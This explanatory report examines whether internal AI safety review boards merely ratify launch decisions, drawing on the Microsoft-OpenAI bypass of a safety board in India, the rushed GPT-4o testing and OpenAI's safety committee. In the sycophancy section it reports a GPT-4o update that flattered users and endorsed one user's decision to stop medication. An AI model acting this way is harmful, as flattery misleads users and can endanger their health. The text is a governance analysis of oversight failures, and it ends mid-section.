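# Internal safety review boards at AI developers: whether they only ratify decisions already made, and how to tell

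## What a kangaroo court is, and how AI developers review safety

A kangaroo court is a body that holds what looks like a fair hearing after someone has already decided the outcome. The phrase is American slang that was in print by 1841, and its origin is uncertain. The glossary entry *Kangaroo court*, from the St. Lucie Clerk, a court office in Florida, emphasizes the result, a "foregone conclusion" that follows from the tribunal's bias. The encyclopedia entry *Kangaroo Court* traces the term to travelling judges on the US frontier, whose income depended on how many trials they held and sometimes on the fines of the people they convicted. Whether or not the story is true, it illustrates the essential feature of a kangaroo court, a judge with a stake in a particular verdict.

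Companies that build the most capable AI models have staff groups, board committees or outside councils that judge whether a model is safe enough to release or to use inside the company. Critics suspect that some of these bodies approve what management has already decided. This is hard to test because the deliberations are private, so outsiders have to rely on public evidence such as published rules, dates, appointments, resignations and occasional delays.

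### Three bodies that look similar from outside

A rubber-stamp board approves whatever it is given and need not be rigged, whereas a kangaroo court is rigged to produce a particular result. When a research team at the University of Georgia asked corporate directors whether they saw themselves as regulators of their companies, the overwhelming majority said no. *Corporate board members feel their role is to support CEOs*, published by the Terry College of Business, reports that directors feel they lack the time, information or background to judge a chief executive's decisions case by case. Such a board would have approved a different plan just as readily.

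An advisory body gives an opinion and leaves the decision to others. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) gives as one example Microsoft's AETHER Committee, which advises the company's leaders on AI. If management ignores such a body, the advice may be wasted, but the review was not a sham. The problem arises if the company presents the advice to the public as a safety decision.

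A fair body that usually agrees with management is the hardest kind to tell apart from a sham. The best evidence on this comes from ordinary companies. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, in *What Do Boards Really Do?*, read the minutes of board and committee meetings at eleven companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake. Management put a single option before the board on 99% of the issues, and the board voted against the chief executive 3.3% of the time. The boards did more than approve proposals, though the votes alone do not show it. They asked for more information on 8% of issues and took their own initiative on 8.1%, and in 63% of meetings they did at least one of these things or departed from the chief executive's line. These were government-linked companies discussing general business, so the percentages will not carry over to AI, but there too a count of votes would miss most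 of what an active board does.

### From the first tests to release

Most large developers have published a safety framework, a policy that lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and the steps it must take when it finds them. The first appeared in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the AI testing organisation METR, lists twelve companies that had one by December 2025. The policies typically cover a model's ability to help with biological weapons and cyberattacks and to automate AI research.

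This section uses Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out the chain of review in more detail than most, to show how the steps fit together. Version 2 may soon be replaced. OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach in May, but Constantin (2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

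Testers first run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. For biological weapons, the tests cover five stages, from the idea to the release of the agent, and include questions on how to troubleshoot the laboratory work. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal staff group. SAG can conclude that the model has crossed a danger threshold, that it has not, or that the question needs deeper study, for instance by outside experts.

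If the model has crossed a threshold, SAG also needs a Safeguards Report. The report lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, how well they work and how much risk remains. SAG may then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI wants these demands to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

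All of this is a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the executives and can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. Version 2 does not require the committee's approval for every release.

When the company releases the model, it also publishes a system card, a report on its tests and safeguards. This is the only evidence of the review that most outsiders will ever see. OpenAI promises to disclose the scope of testing, the results in each risk category and its reasons for releasing the model, though it reserves the right to redact or summarise.

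Other developers divide the work differently, but executives usually make the final decision. In the policies that METR compares, Cohere's chief executive delegates the decision to the chief scientist. At Amazon, senior leaders make a go/no-go decision, and the people who receive a report that a model has crossed a critical threshold include the senior vice president whose team developed it. Microsoft's executive officers, or their delegates, receive the test documents with a recommendation in favor of deployment, similar to the single option in the Israeli minutes. Naver, a South Korean company, is an exception because its board or the board's risk committee makes the final decision.

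Decisions about internal use matter too, since staff often use the newest models before the public does. OpenAI's latest account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that far less is known about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes reversing the usual arrangement, so that a staff team would write the report and an independent board would make the final decision on internal use.

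### How a properly constituted body can be unable to say no

A review body can have a charter, qualified members and careful minutes and still be unable to change the outcome, sometimes because it meets too late. If the company has already announced a launch date, signed up customers or given its staff access to the model, a refusal means undoing a commitment, which gets harder each week. Predetermination means that executives made the decision before the review that was meant to inform it. Their hope to release the product doesn't prove this by itself, and courts that supervise public bodies also distinguish predetermination from merely leaning one way.

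A board's lack of power is easier to document. Schuett and colleagues think it "very difficult, if not impossible" to make an internal board's decisions legally binding. Management can disband such a board, and members who argue for unwelcome measures have less protection from repercussions than outsiders would. A contract can bind a company to an external board, but a company that breaks the contract is only liable for the breach. In 2023, the only ethics board with binding decisions was Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content on Facebook and Instagram. A board without such power can still publish its view, or its members can resign. OpenAI says its leadership can decide without SAG, which has no ability to "filibuster".

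A company can also influence a review board by choosing and paying its members. OpenAI's leadership appoints SAG's members and its chair. Terms last one year, so a member who delays a launch will soon depend on the same executives for reappointment. Meta tried to make its Oversight Board less financially dependent on the company by funding it through a trust, several years in advance, although Meta also appointed the trustees.

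Members who are free to object may still lack the information they need to do so. A company can withhold facts, overemphasize some of them, deliver them late or bury them in long documents, and Schuett and colleagues point out that it may do so unintentionally. SAG can request deeper tests and seek independent expert opinion on the evidence, but this is only a partial remedy because it has to suspect a gap before it will ask.

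Finally, management may be able to rewrite the rules that the review body applies. All twelve policies in METR's comparison provide for updates, and they should, because the science of testing is young. But it matters who controls the changes. At OpenAI, SAG reviews proposed amendments and makes a recommendation, and leadership decides, as it does for releases. OpenAI can also lower its safeguards without an amendment if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker protection. It must then acknowledge the change publicly, judge that overall risk does not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the rival. These are real conditions, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

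### Six signs

The table lists signs of these weaknesses that someone outside the company can look for. Each sign can have an innocent explanation, so no single one is conclusive.

| Sign | What to look for | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion fixed before review | A launch, contract or firm date that precedes the end of the review | Companies plan ahead, and dates can move |
| No binding power | Rules that let someone else release the model over the body's objection | The body only ever claimed to advise |
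| Dependent members | Management appoints, pays or can remove them | Insiders know the product and get information sooner |
| No record of reversal | No known refusal, delay or added condition | Engineers fixed the problems earlier, or the company kept the changes private |
| No appeal or protected dissent | No route past the decision-maker, or reprisals against staff who object | Staff had no serious disagreement, or used a confidential channel |
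| Rules changed when they would bind | A weaker threshold or safeguard just as a model reaches the old one | New evidence showed that the old rule was wrong |

Binding power, appointments and appeal routes, which outsiders can often find in the published rules, show only that management *could* fix an outcome. To show that it did so in a particular case, outsiders need to know when executives committed themselves, when the tests ended and when the rule changed. If a review stopped or changed a release that management wanted, the body was not a formality on that occasion, however dependent its members were. The table omits filtered information because outsiders rarely see it.

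Lawyers have found much the same weaknesses in private arbitration. Stempel (2007), in *Keeping Arbitrations from Becoming Kangaroo Courts*, proposed licences for arbitrators in mass arbitrations, a default duty to follow the substantive law, and appeals like those from trial courts. Stempel would let the parties to traditional commercial arbitration opt out of much of this. That is reasonable when both sides have chosen their forum, but people whom a released AI model might harm did not choose the board that reviewed it.

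### Where the comparison fails

A kangaroo court convicts a defendant who is present and has every reason to protest. A safety board, by contrast, errs by clearing an unsafe product, which pleases the team that built the model. The people at risk are absent and may not know that a review took place. Schuett and colleagues observe that AI companies are in many cases detached from the people their systems affect most, who often belong to historically marginalised communities.

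A rigged safety review is too lenient, so the warning sign is a run of approvals, rather than the run of convictions that would raise suspicion about a court. An appeal is of little use if nobody with a grievance knows there is a decision to appeal. The nearest substitute is an employee who objects, so protecting dissent matters a great deal. Microsoft, for example, offers staff a reporting channel with the option of anonymity and protection from retaliation, according to METR.

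Also, when a board wrongly refuses a release, the company loses out at once, whereas the harm from a wrong approval may take months to appear and falls mostly on other people. Even an honest board under no pressure from executives will therefore hear more about wrong refusals than about wrong approvals.

### What an unbroken run of approvals means

Critics read a long run of approvals as evidence that the answer was never in doubt. OpenAI's formal rules give them some support, because leadership can override the company's Safety Advisory Group (SAG). Approval is weak reassurance if the executives who want a launch can overrule the reviewers. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, published in July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies on safety, urged OpenAI to end this override power and to evaluate the risks of internal use before broad use begins.

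Developers say that formal refusals are rare because engineers fix the problems before the final review. Their procedures are consistent with this. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes the standard process, in which a company assesses a risk, reduces it and assesses it again until it is acceptable. If the company cannot make the risk acceptable, it should halt the release or recall the model. At the review METR quotes, Meta's leaders can ask for more testing or information, require more mitigation, or approve. None of these is a flat refusal, though a separate rule requires Meta to stop development if it cannot mitigate a critical risk. SAG's three options are similar. A model that is sent back twice for more work and then approved will appear in the public record as one approval.

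The answer is plausible, but a company whose reviewers had never changed anything could give the same one. A dated record of the earlier rounds would distinguish the two companies by showing what the testers found, what the engineers changed and how the second test turned out. OpenAI commits to documenting SAG's decisions and reasoning and lets employees request a summary, while the public gets the system card.

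A lack of public reports of a board opposing management is also poor evidence for critics who say the board only ratifies decisions. In the Israeli minutes, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach found that four chief executives left their posts and that boards had clearly forced out at least two of them, which nobody could have learned from public sources.

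## The Microsoft and OpenAI Deployment Safety Board: a review that was skipped, 2022 to 2023

In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, then unreleased, on users of its Bing search engine in India. The two companies had a joint board to approve such deployments, but it had not reviewed this one. A former OpenAI employee made the episode public in 2024. More about the board came out in May 2026, when a jury in Oakland, California, heard Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The board had no chance to approve or refuse the test until the model was already in use, which is a different problem from a suspiciously long run of approvals.

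### What the board had to approve

The Deployment Safety Board was a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI and supplied its computing power. In an October 2023 update for the UK AI Safety Summit, OpenAI (2023) wrote that the board "approves decisions by either party" to deploy models above a certain level of capability. On paper, this gave it more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which only makes recommendations. The board's authority covered only deployment, not decisions about whether to train a model.

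Microsoft described the procedure in its paper for the summit. The companies jointly set capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one went to the board before its first release or its use in another product. Staff prepared detailed files on how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks, including the results of adversarial tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Microsoft then ran a separate safety review of the finished product.

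Neither description names the board's members or gives the threshold. Two members of Congress were still asking Altman in August 2024 what the threshold was and how the board reached decisions (Warren and Trahan, 2024). The companies' accounts of the board's history also don't quite match. OpenAI called GPT-4 the first deployment eligible for review, but Microsoft dated the board's processes to 2021 and wrote that "several frontier models" had gone through them. A Microsoft spokesman later said that a "predecessor" of the board had approved GPT-4 technology in early 2023. An outsider therefore can't be sure which body Microsoft should have asked in 2022 or who sat on it.

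### The test in India

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who joined OpenAI in 2022 and quit in April 2024, described the test to the New York Times that June (Roose, 2024). He said colleagues had told him that Microsoft began the test without the safety board's approval. By this secondhand account, the board learned of the test from a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from rolling the product out more widely.

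Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, he said Bing had in fact run "a small flight", a trial on a limited number of live users, which mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. He said the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand but approved them later. OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, responded to the employees' wider criticism in general terms, saying the company was proud of its safety record and gave staff ways to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline.

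The admission is good evidence that the test took place and that nobody reviewed it first, because it was against interest and followed a denial. It leaves open whether the board could have halted the wider launch and chose not to. Shaw originally said that the predecessor body had reviewed and approved the early 2023 release. Kokotajlo's broader complaint that OpenAI's safety procedures rarely seemed to slow anything down is one employee's impression.

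The board approved the tests afterwards, which suggests that the companies thought the rule applied. Microsoft might have argued that a small trial of an unfinished model fell outside the rule, and because the threshold was secret, nobody outside the companies could have contradicted it.

### Three enhancements and one approval

In the winter of 2022, OpenAI's directors sat on a nonprofit board meant to oversee the commercial company. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told them that winter that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also did not tell the directors about the test in India, according to the same account.

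If the account is right, what Altman told the directors is more serious than the test. The product team may have started the trial early because it misunderstood the rules. By that account, though, Altman reported three approvals when there was only one, and so misled the directors, through carelessness or intent, about something that would have reassured them. There might be an innocent explanation, such as Altman counting an approval he assumed would come.

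Toner had made a more general complaint in public by May 2024. Fortune (2024) reported her saying that Altman had lied to other directors to try to push her off the board, after she co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* recounts that two directors who joined later, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, responded to the former directors' criticisms by citing a review by the law firm WilmerHale. The review rejected the idea that any safety concern had made it necessary to replace Altman. Their response addresses his dismissal but doesn't establish how many enhancements the safety board had approved.

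### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave the most direct testimony about an attempt to avoid the board, in a video deposition that the court saw on 6 May 2026. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury* that Murati said Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no".

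According to AI Directory, Murati found that Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive, gave an account that did not match Altman's, and she had the model reviewed anyway. Neither report of her testimony names the model.

The next day, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo named a model. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reported from the courtroom that Molo contended Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, an updated version of GPT-4, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. If Murati and Molo meant the same model, their accounts conflict, because Murati said the review went ahead. Molo's account was a premise he put to an expert witness, not evidence. The safest reading is that Altman, by Murati's sworn account, wrongly said the model was exempt, and that the public evidence does not establish that it was released without review.

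The expert was David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School. His job was to say what the facts would mean if Musk's side proved them. He said a nonprofit's board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's team was paying him $1,500 an hour, and he estimated his total so far at $300,000 to $375,000. His opinion is still sensible, but it adds no evidence of what happened.

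### What Campbell told the jury

Rosie Campbell worked on safety at OpenAI from 2021 until 2024, when the company dissolved her team. The team studied the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do anything a person can. She testified on 7 May 2026 and raised the Indian test herself. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that she said the model did not present a huge risk, but that the precedent concerned her. She argued that, before the technology became more powerful, OpenAI needed safety processes that it knew people reliably followed.

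An outside tester of GPT-4 had reached a similar view from testing the model. In Cognitive Revolution's *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, the tester recalls that a version OpenAI expected to refuse dangerous requests failed to refuse a question about how to kill as many people as possible. The tester still told OpenAI that the launch would do more good than harm, but warned that the company was nowhere near having the model under control and that the next generation might be too dangerous to release without advances in safety.

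Under cross-examination, Campbell agreed that OpenAI probably needed a great deal of money to build AGI, although Piedmont Exedra reported her saying that the computing power required for commercial products was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". She also accepted that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's own AI company. This second concession helped the defence because it made Musk a less credible champion of safety. Neither concession contradicts her account of India, which Microsoft had already admitted.

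Altman testified on 12 May. *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (Axios, 2026) reports that he rejected Musk's central claim, that OpenAI and Microsoft had in effect tried to steal a charity. The jury rejected the lawsuit later that month (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The case was about OpenAI's shift away from its original nonprofit form, so the verdict neither confirms nor refutes the testimony about the safety board. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's current safety committee, also testified at the trial.

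### What a bypass shows

In India, the board held no review until after the deployment, so the review was skipped rather than staged as a sham. The weakness was that Microsoft needed the board's approval on paper but could give users access to the model without it. Microsoft already had the model, and apparently no withheld password or missing signature stopped its product team. Anyone who had judged the board by its published description would have overestimated it, so written powers should be treated with some caution even when they look strong.

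The later approval comes closer to a formality. The board could still have ended the test or attached conditions to the wider launch, but it could no longer decide whether Indian users should be given access to the model at all. The late review would have been worth something if the board had demanded changes, but Shaw mentioned only that approval followed.

The other two episodes count, if anything, against the idea that the board was a rubber stamp. It had approved only one of three enhancements, and may have refused the other two or not yet reached them. An executive who tells a colleague that the lawyers have waived a review concedes that a review is normally due. Even a formality takes time, and the detailed files that Microsoft describes would have been a nuisance to prepare, but people have less reason to avoid a board that they expect to approve their request at once.

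The Indian test itself has a reasonable defence. Microsoft lists gradual release among its safety measures for Bing's chatbot, since a limited trial can expose problems before most users meet them. A board that insisted on a full review before every small trial could make the final product less safe. This supports a written exemption, agreed in advance, with a limit on the number of users and a duty to report what went wrong, but it doesn't justify letting the team that wants the trial decide to postpone the review.

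### How the directors found out, and whether an outsider could have

According to Kokotajlo, the safety board learned of the test from Bing's odd behaviour. OpenAI's directors were in a worse position because they relied on Altman to tell them what the company was doing. They eventually learned of the test some other way, since TechCrunch lists the Indian deployment among the warning signs that led them to dismiss him briefly in November 2023. Tasha McCauley, a director who voted to dismiss him, explained the difficulty in a video deposition that the jury saw on the day Campbell testified. She said the directors oversaw the company mainly through information from its management, and had little confidence that this information allowed them "to make decisions in an informed way". She said Altman had also failed to tell them about the decision to launch ChatGPT.

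On 23 November 2022, someone complained on a Microsoft support page about rude replies from a chatbot called "Sidney". Ben Schmidt, an executive at the data-mapping firm Nomic, found the post in February 2023, shortly after Microsoft had launched its new Bing and users had begun to report similar behaviour. Digital Trends reported that the trials in India and Indonesia took place between November and January. Fortune (2023) quoted the AI critic Gary Marcus, who was appalled that Microsoft might have known of the problem in November and launched anyway.

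Within three months Schmidt, a member of the public, had found the test and a sign that it was going badly, but could not see which model was behind the replies or that the approval was missing. Even now the complaint proves little about GPT-4, because the trial mixed GPT-4's results with others and the rude replies may have come from a different system. Microsoft's paper for the UK summit, eight months later, described many rounds of testing before Bing's limited preview, but its account of that launch did not mention India.

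It took an insider to establish that the board had been bypassed, and at first even his account was not enough. While Microsoft's denial stood, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* said that anyone looking for jaw-dropping allegations would probably be disappointed, and noted that Microsoft denied Kokotajlo's one specific complaint. That was a fair reading of the evidence available that day. Kokotajlo had refused to sign OpenAI's standard exit agreement, which barred departing staff from criticising the company, and had been prepared to lose shares worth about $1.7 million as a result. OpenAI later said it would release former employees from such terms.

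Warren and Trahan asked OpenAI for a list of every time a product had bypassed its safety procedures, and for a chart of who could veto a release and who could overrule the veto. Much less information would have been enough to check the Indian test. If the companies had published the date of each approval and the model it covered, Schmidt could have compared that list with the November complaint and seen that the approval came later.

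## GPT-4o: a launch date set before the tests, and an update released over testers' doubts

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, which became ChatGPT's default model, on 13 May 2024. Unlike Microsoft in India, OpenAI reviewed the model first, but staff complained that leaders had already set the launch date, so the review had to fit into the time left. Eleven months later, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o despite doubts from some of its expert testers, and withdrew it within days.

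### How the launch unfolded

The Washington Post first reported the story on 12 July 2024, and the Sun Journal also carried the report. The Post's sources were three people who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation, and a representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests models for catastrophic risks. GPT-4o was the company's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework. *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) added details from its own anonymous sources. A few more dates come from OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024).

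| When | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early March 2024 | Outside testers start work on early versions | OpenAI |
| April at the latest | Leaders have chosen a May launch, and the preparedness team sees that time for tests will be tight | Sun Journal |
| A few weeks before launch | The team begins to rehearse its tests | Sun Journal |
| Some time before the tests | OpenAI invites staff to a launch party | Sun Journal |
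| Run-up to launch | Testers get a single week, or nine days by the second account | Sun Journal; Kahn and colleagues |
| 13 May | OpenAI launches GPT-4o, a day before Google's developer conference | Kahn and colleagues |
| Late June | Outside testers are still working on the model | OpenAI |
| 8 August | OpenAI publishes the system card | OpenAI |

Neither news report gives the date when the testers received the final model or when the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) received its scorecard of risk ratings. The team warned SAG in advance that it would have limited time. The representative also said the rehearsals were meant to have "all systems go the moment we have the model". The launch date was therefore set before the testers had the final version.

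According to Kahn and colleagues, OpenAI chose to launch GPT-4o on 13 May to draw attention away from Google. One of their sources said safety teams worked more than 20 hours a day and pleaded with Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, for more time. Murati had sometimes delayed earlier launches for the safety teams, over the objections of commercial teams, but this time she said the date could not change. On launch day the tests were not entirely finished or verified, though the safety team's preliminary view was that the model was safe to release.

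If that source is right, the refusal is much better evidence of a fixed date than the party. A company can easily cancel a party, and staff expected GPT-4o to pass. The earlier delays also count in OpenAI's favour because they suggest its safety teams could sometimes change a launch.

### OpenAI's reply

The preparedness representative accepted that the timing had been "squeezed" but said a week was enough to complete the tests. When he realised in April that time would be short, he spoke to company leaders, including Murati, and they agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team then held its dry runs and lined up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. He said top executives fully supported the team, but conceded that this was "just not the best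 way to do it" and that the team was rethinking its whole approach.

Lindsey Held, OpenAI's spokeswoman, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said it had run extensive internal and external tests, had at first held back some multimedia features for more safety work, and would allow more time in future. OpenAI later told Kahn and colleagues that only its own safety and readiness processes determine its release dates, which is hard to reconcile with its representative's account of tests shortened to meet a date. Bloomberg (2024) reported that when five senators asked about its safety policies, the company replied with a general promise of "rigorous safety protocols at every stage of our process".

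Some critics have claimed more than the reporting supports. US Senator Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman that the Post had quoted multiple employees admitting that OpenAI "squeezed" and "skirted" its safety protocols. In the article, both words come from the one representative, who said he did not think the team had skirted the tests.

Plaintiffs in lawsuits over harm to ChatGPT users blame Altman. One family alleges that he moved the deadline up to compete with Google, which "made proper safety testing impossible", the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that he personally overruled the safety team and cut months of testing to a week. The two news reports don't confirm these details. In them, it was Murati who refused more time, and neither mentions a plan for months of tests. OpenAI has argued that GPT-4o had extensive mental-health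 evaluations before launch, according to Times of AI.

### Whether the fallback left the outcome open

If the fallback was real, the fixed date left the outcome at least partly open. The launch would go ahead on 13 May whatever the tests found, but the results would determine which model users received, and switching to the older version would have been a reversal.

The plan, as the representative described it, covered alarming results but not unfinished tests. If testers ran out of time, they might find nothing alarming, and the new model would go out by default. Under a stricter plan, OpenAI would have launched the older version unless the team had finished testing the new one.

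The older version also had to be one the company would really have launched. If it was visibly worse, executives who wanted to outshine Google would have had a strong reason to treat an unclear result as harmless. Some alarming results would have applied to both versions, for instance if testers had found a better way to draw out a dangerous ability that the older model shared.

Some evidence supports OpenAI. Its system card describes tests throughout training and a "final sweep" before launch, which fits the claim that the team already had results for an earlier version. The money spent on evaluators suggests that the team wanted real answers, although a company that only needed a completed scorecard might have spent it too. Murati may have refused because a delay seemed less necessary with a tested model in reserve.

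The fallback is plausible, but the only public evidence for it is the word of one anonymous representative. To show that it was real, OpenAI could release a dated message from April that named the older version, along with that version's test scores, the definition of "alarming" and the name of whoever could order the switch. Evidence that engineers had the older version ready to serve the public on launch day would help even more. The dry runs don't show this because they were rehearsals of the tests, and nobody has described a rehearsal of the switch.

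### What came out after the launch

SAG recommended rating GPT-4o borderline medium for persuasion (its power to change people's minds) and low for the other three risks. The rules allowed release at medium or below. In OpenAI's experiments on political opinions, GPT-4o's articles and chatbots were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, but were more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons. OpenAI says it registered the thresholds beforehand, which would have made it harder to adjust the rating to suit the launch.

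A source told Kahn and colleagues that a safety researcher later found the model might deserve a "high" rating, which would have barred its release. OpenAI attributed the higher scores to a flaw in the later tests. Outsiders can't settle that dispute, but the fallback was meant for results like a possible "high", and this one came when the model was already in use.

OpenAI moved more slowly on the voice feature, first releasing GPT-4o with text output only while outside testers kept working on the model until late June. Testing had shown that the model occasionally began imitating the user's voice, so OpenAI added a separate program that cuts off any unapproved voice. After further training, the model correctly refused to identify a speaker 98% of the time, up from 83%. If OpenAI held voice back for safety reasons, as Held's statement suggests, review did change part of the product, but the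 feature may simply have been unfinished.

In September 2024, the release of o1, a model built for harder reasoning, became an early test of OpenAI's promise of more time. One source told Kahn and colleagues that many of Murati's teams thought the model was not ready and that management overruled them. Altman reportedly wanted a fast release to impress investors. Two members of the board's safety committee defended the launch as rigorous. In October, a team was still refining o1's responses, a step that OpenAI normally completes before a launch.

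### The April 2025 update

With the April 2025 update, the problem was instead that OpenAI gave other evidence more weight than the reviewers' evidence. The update made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* lists reported replies, including one that endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is a fairly frank account of the decision. The company checked updates with automated tests of ability and behaviour, safety tests, hands-on trials by experts, and A/B tests, which give the new version to a small number of users and compare their reactions. The safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.

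Some of the expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. OpenAI considered holding the update back on the testers' word alone, then released it because of the users' response. It now calls that decision "the wrong call". The update had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward agreeable answers, so a test of whether users liked the new version was poorly suited to catching this problem.

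The testers' warning may have been more specific than OpenAI's account suggests. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone set up a Slack channel to discuss the new version's sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Both statements could be true if the discussion stayed outside the formal test results. Employees also said users of this version were more likely to come back daily, a measure that had become important to the product team.

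OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about a day. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the restored version, from late March, was also one that Altman had called too sycophantic. OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose the model's gains in maths, science and coding.

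The company then changed its review rules, promising to treat behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as grounds to block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement and the A/B results look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give hands-on testing more weight, and in some cases let volunteers try a model early. These changes address the mistake, but the company's post doesn't specify who may block a launch or whether the product's managers can lift the block. Commercial pressure also continued. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT announced a "Code Orange" over competition, linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

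### Comparing dates from outside

The GPT-4o launch suggests a simple check that outsiders can repeat for other releases. They can put in order the dates when the company committed to a launch, finished testing and review, and released the model. If the commitment came before testing and review ended, that is evidence that the decision was predetermined, and the evidence is stronger if the commitment would have been hard to break. Courts use a version of this check on public bodies.

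Some of the dates can be found from launch events, rivals' conference schedules and system cards. According to GPT-4o's system card, two independent groups, METR and Apollo Research, assessed the model after the text launch, so their findings cannot have influenced that launch. But the fixed date, the party and the compressed week of testing became public only because staff talked to reporters.

OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card almost three months after the launch, but that delay doesn't show when SAG met. Warren and Trahan cite a statement from 21 May 2024 in which OpenAI said SAG makes its recommendations before deployment. OpenAI was describing its general practice and gave no date for SAG's recommendations on GPT-4o.

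Setting a launch date before the tests is weaker evidence that the review only ratified the decision if the company had tested a nearly identical version before choosing the date, so that the last round was only a check. It is also weaker evidence if the company has moved earlier launch dates when testers asked, or has a documented fallback. It is stronger evidence if the company refused to grant more time. A date announced after the review is less informative, because the company may have settled on it privately beforehand.

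The check would have found nothing in April 2025, because there was no earlier commitment to compare with the tests. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement after the withdrawal, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and left out the testers' doubts, which OpenAI disclosed in a longer account on 2 May. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. If it also stated in those notices when testing ended and whether any tester had objected, outsiders could check the next update without waiting for a leak.

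## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee: its powers and its recorded delays

Fifteen days after the GPT-4o launch, OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee (SSC). It began as an advisory group that included the chief executive. It now has the power to halt a release, and its chair has testified that it twice formally asked for a delay. Critics of internal safety boards say this kind of evidence is missing, so it matters how much the two delays prove.

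### From advice to a power to delay

In its first form, the committee could hardly have resisted management. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, led it with two other directors, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, and with Sam Altman, whose launches it would judge. OpenAI (2024) also appointed five of its own staff, including the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness and security. The committee had 90 days to examine the company's safeguards and would then make recommendations to the full board. OpenAI promised to publish an update on the recommendations it adopted, but not on any it rejected.

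The company restructured the committee that September and described the changes in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed, as did Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general who had joined in June. Altman and the five staff members were no longer listed as members. Company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests for major releases, and the committee gained the authority, "along with the full board", to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The wording leaves unclear whether the committee could delay a release if the other directors disagreed.

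OpenAI said in the same announcement that the committee had reviewed o1, the reasoning model that some staff reportedly thought was not ready. The board document setting out the committee's authority is dated 15 September 2024, one day before the announcement. The committee therefore probably finished reviewing o1 when it could only advise, so that review is poor evidence of how it would use a veto.

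### What the attorneys general secured

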